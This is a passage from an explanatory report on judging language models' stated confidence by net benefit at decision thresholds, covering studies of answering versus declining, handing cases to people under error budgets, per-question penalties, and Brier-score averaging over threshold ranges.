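At a threshold of 40%, the user accepts every answer from both models, so it makes no difference which one they use. X's miscalibration lowers the net benefit at this threshold. If X stated 30% on its weaker answers, the user would check them and the net benefit would rise to 0.42.

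### Answering or declining

Some researchers now score language models this way, with declining to answer taking the place of checking. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, and declining scored zero. If the penalty is λ, the average score is the net benefit at a threshold of λ/(1 + λ), so the highest penalty, 100, implies a threshold of 99%.

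The models hardly reacted. They kept answering nearly every question, and their stated confidence stayed the same. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if each model had answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. These are average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, adjusted for the size of the penalty:

| Model | Average confidence | ECE | Score with its own choices | Score with the threshold rule |
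|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved the scores of all ten models, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the confidence is useful. But every score stayed below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. By the clinical definition, stated confidence was harmful at these thresholds. The ECE is a poor guide to the size of that harm. The first three models have nearly the same ECE, but Gemini lost far more than the other two under the rule, probably because it more often stated a confidence above 91%, the lowest threshold in this comparison. The exam is also an unfavourable test because of how its questions were selected.

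Other evidence suggests that models do use their confidence to some extent when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B could decline to answer, and tended to when its confidence, measured separately, was below about 39%. That threshold suits a user for whom a wrong answer does only 0.63 times as much harm as a right answer does good. When the researchers gave the model explicit thresholds, it followed them imperfectly. A one-point increase in confidence offset only about a two-thirds-point increase in the threshold.

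Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, separate the effects of calibration and discrimination. They used Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 65% and 85%. In one method, the model chose whether to answer, while in the others it always answered and a filter released the answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeded the threshold. The score is the net benefit multiplied by (1 − t), where t is the threshold, averaged over the two thresholds.

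| Method | TriviaQA (2,000 questions) | NQ-Open (500 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Filter: model's probability that the answer is "True" | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Filter: the same probability after recalibration | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Filter: a copy of the model trained to spot wrong answers | +0.042 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration alone turned a harmful filter into a useful one without changing its AUROC of 0.779. Almost all of the gain came at the 65% threshold, where the net benefit was about 0.14. At the 85% threshold, the recalibrated filter released two of the 2,000 answers, while the trained filter, with an AUROC of 0.852, released about a fifth of the 2,000, and 89% of those were right.

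Terven and colleagues fitted every correction on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, all four methods scored worse than never answering. Part of the loss came from grading that required an exact match with the answer key. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that had been marked wrong. Regrading these raised the trained filter's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, close enough to zero that chance could explain the difference.

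### Handing cases to a person

Other studies set an error budget, the highest acceptable error rate among the answers that nobody checks. A budget of 20% is closely related to a threshold of 80%, because net benefit at that threshold is positive only if more than 80% of the accepted answers are right. But researchers may choose any cut-off on the confidence scale that meets the budget, so a model that states 99% confidence when it is right 85% of the time can pass. These studies therefore test how well confidence ranks the answers, and recalibration that preserves the ranking can't change the result.

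Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight open-weight models whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The 3,888 images came from 100 healthy volunteers and 150 people treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. On the glioma patients' images, no cut-off met a 5% error budget for any model, even though the researchers searched for one after seeing the results. With a 10% budget, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the images and no other model more than 2.5%.

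Stated confidence mostly reflected which answer a model gave. Gemma-4-12B averaged 97% when it reported a tumour and about 91% when it did not, whether it was right or wrong. For two of the models, accepting every "tumour" answer regardless of confidence covered more images within the 20% budget than any confidence cut-off did. Results on the healthy volunteers' scans would have been dangerously reassuring. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the 20% budget on those scans without referring any images, but only because it rarely reports a tumour, and it found just 4% of the lesions in the glioma patients.

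Shen also tested referral on the 11 small models after correcting their stated confidence with Platt scaling. Even an ECE as low as 0.02 did not make them safe to use without review. Shen required 95% certainty, based on 200 questions, that the error rate of the accepted answers was within a set limit. With a 20% limit, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test qualified, and with a 10% limit none did. In two of the three, the model was already right about 90% of the time and the cut-off accepted nearly every answer. Filtering by confidence made a substantial difference only for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where the cut-off kept 43.6% of the answers and their error rate was 14.2%, compared with 21.5% for all answers.

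When a model states its confidence in round numbers, many cases can end up with the same probability, which makes it hard to choose which diagnoses to check. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that interviews simulated patients, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. On 551 acute cases, more than 60% of its stated probabilities were 1.0 or 0.95. A hospital that wanted 98% of the unchecked diagnoses to be right could accept anywhere from 40% to 60% of the cases without review, depending on how it ordered those with the same probability.

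Their alternative hides the diagnosis and the reasoning from the model, asks it whether the collected evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis, and calculates a score from the probabilities it gives to five possible replies. This produced 551 different scores. The diagnosis was correct in 98.9% of the highest-scoring half of cases, compared with 84% of all cases. The method did not work on cases from many specialties, where the model was right less than half the time and Qiu and colleagues' procedure sent every case to a doctor.

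### Many users, many thresholds

ADNEX supports one decision, and its users roughly agree on the range of thresholds. Chatbot users don't share a range, since someone preparing for a pub quiz may accept an answer with a 50% chance of being right, while a nurse asking about a dose may want 99.9%. The developer doesn't know which of them is asking.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each question its own penalty for a mistake. Half of its 15,000 questions are answerable, and the other half are ones a model should decline, for example because information is missing. Language models compared the questions in groups of four and picked those where a mistake would have the most and the least serious consequences. The researchers used these choices to calculate each question's penalty, L. Human judgments of 1,500 questions gave a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.71).

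They also charge the model a cost R for declining a question it could have answered, which lowers the threshold to

(L − R) / (1 + L)

If a mistake loses nine points, the confidence threshold for answering is 90% when declining loses nothing and 70% when declining loses two points. The ranking of 20 models was fairly stable for refusal penalties between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially from 16 upwards, so no single ranking is right for every use. Accuracy was also a poor substitute for the overall utility score, which runs from 0 to 1. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their utility scores were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.75. When Lei and colleagues used stated confidence to decide which responses to keep first, the score rose by 0.03 to 0.07 for the five models they tried.

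Evaluations can account for users' different thresholds by publishing results for a range of them, as a decision curve does. This is easy for stated confidence because models state only a few distinct values. Any user can calculate the net benefit at their own threshold from a table of the number of right and wrong answers at each value. For Models X and Y, four numbers per model determine the whole curve.

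Another reply is to average over thresholds with a proper scoring rule, a score that a forecaster can expect to do best on by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains language models with a version of it to state better confidences. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain its link to decisions. At a threshold t, define

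loss = t × share of answers wrong but accepted + (1 − t) × share right but not accepted

With the loss written this way, the Brier score is exactly twice the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It is 0.17 for Model X and 0.25 for Model Y, so it reflects a difference that the ECE does not.

This average gives thresholds nobody would use the same weight as realistic ones. Melissa Assel, Daniel Sjoberg and Andrew Vickers made this objection to the Brier score in 2017. Flores and colleagues answer it by averaging only over a plausible range. The average loss between 70% and 90% is 0.07 for X and 0.17 for Y, a much wider gap than over all thresholds.

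The range of decision thresholds used to compare models can reverse their ranking. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they offer tamoxifen to prevent it. Proposed thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models of that risk. The one they had tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, compared with 0.0263 for the others) but the lowest loss across thresholds from 1.66% to 3%.

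Differences in accuracy between language models affect this loss, just as they affect the Brier score. A model that got every question wrong with 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score of 0, but its net benefit would be 0 because it would never give the user an answer to act on. Loss and net benefit can therefore rank language models differently, and net benefit is closer to what the user gains.

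All of these measures require a definite action. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) advises against using decision curves for free text, open-ended dialogue or unrestricted use of tools. A company can calculate the net benefit of merging a model's code changes without review, or of letting a model such as Laya approve invoices, because it can count the right and wrong actions and estimate what each is worth. In a long conversation about a user's symptoms, it is unclear which statement the user will act on, or what they would have done otherwise.
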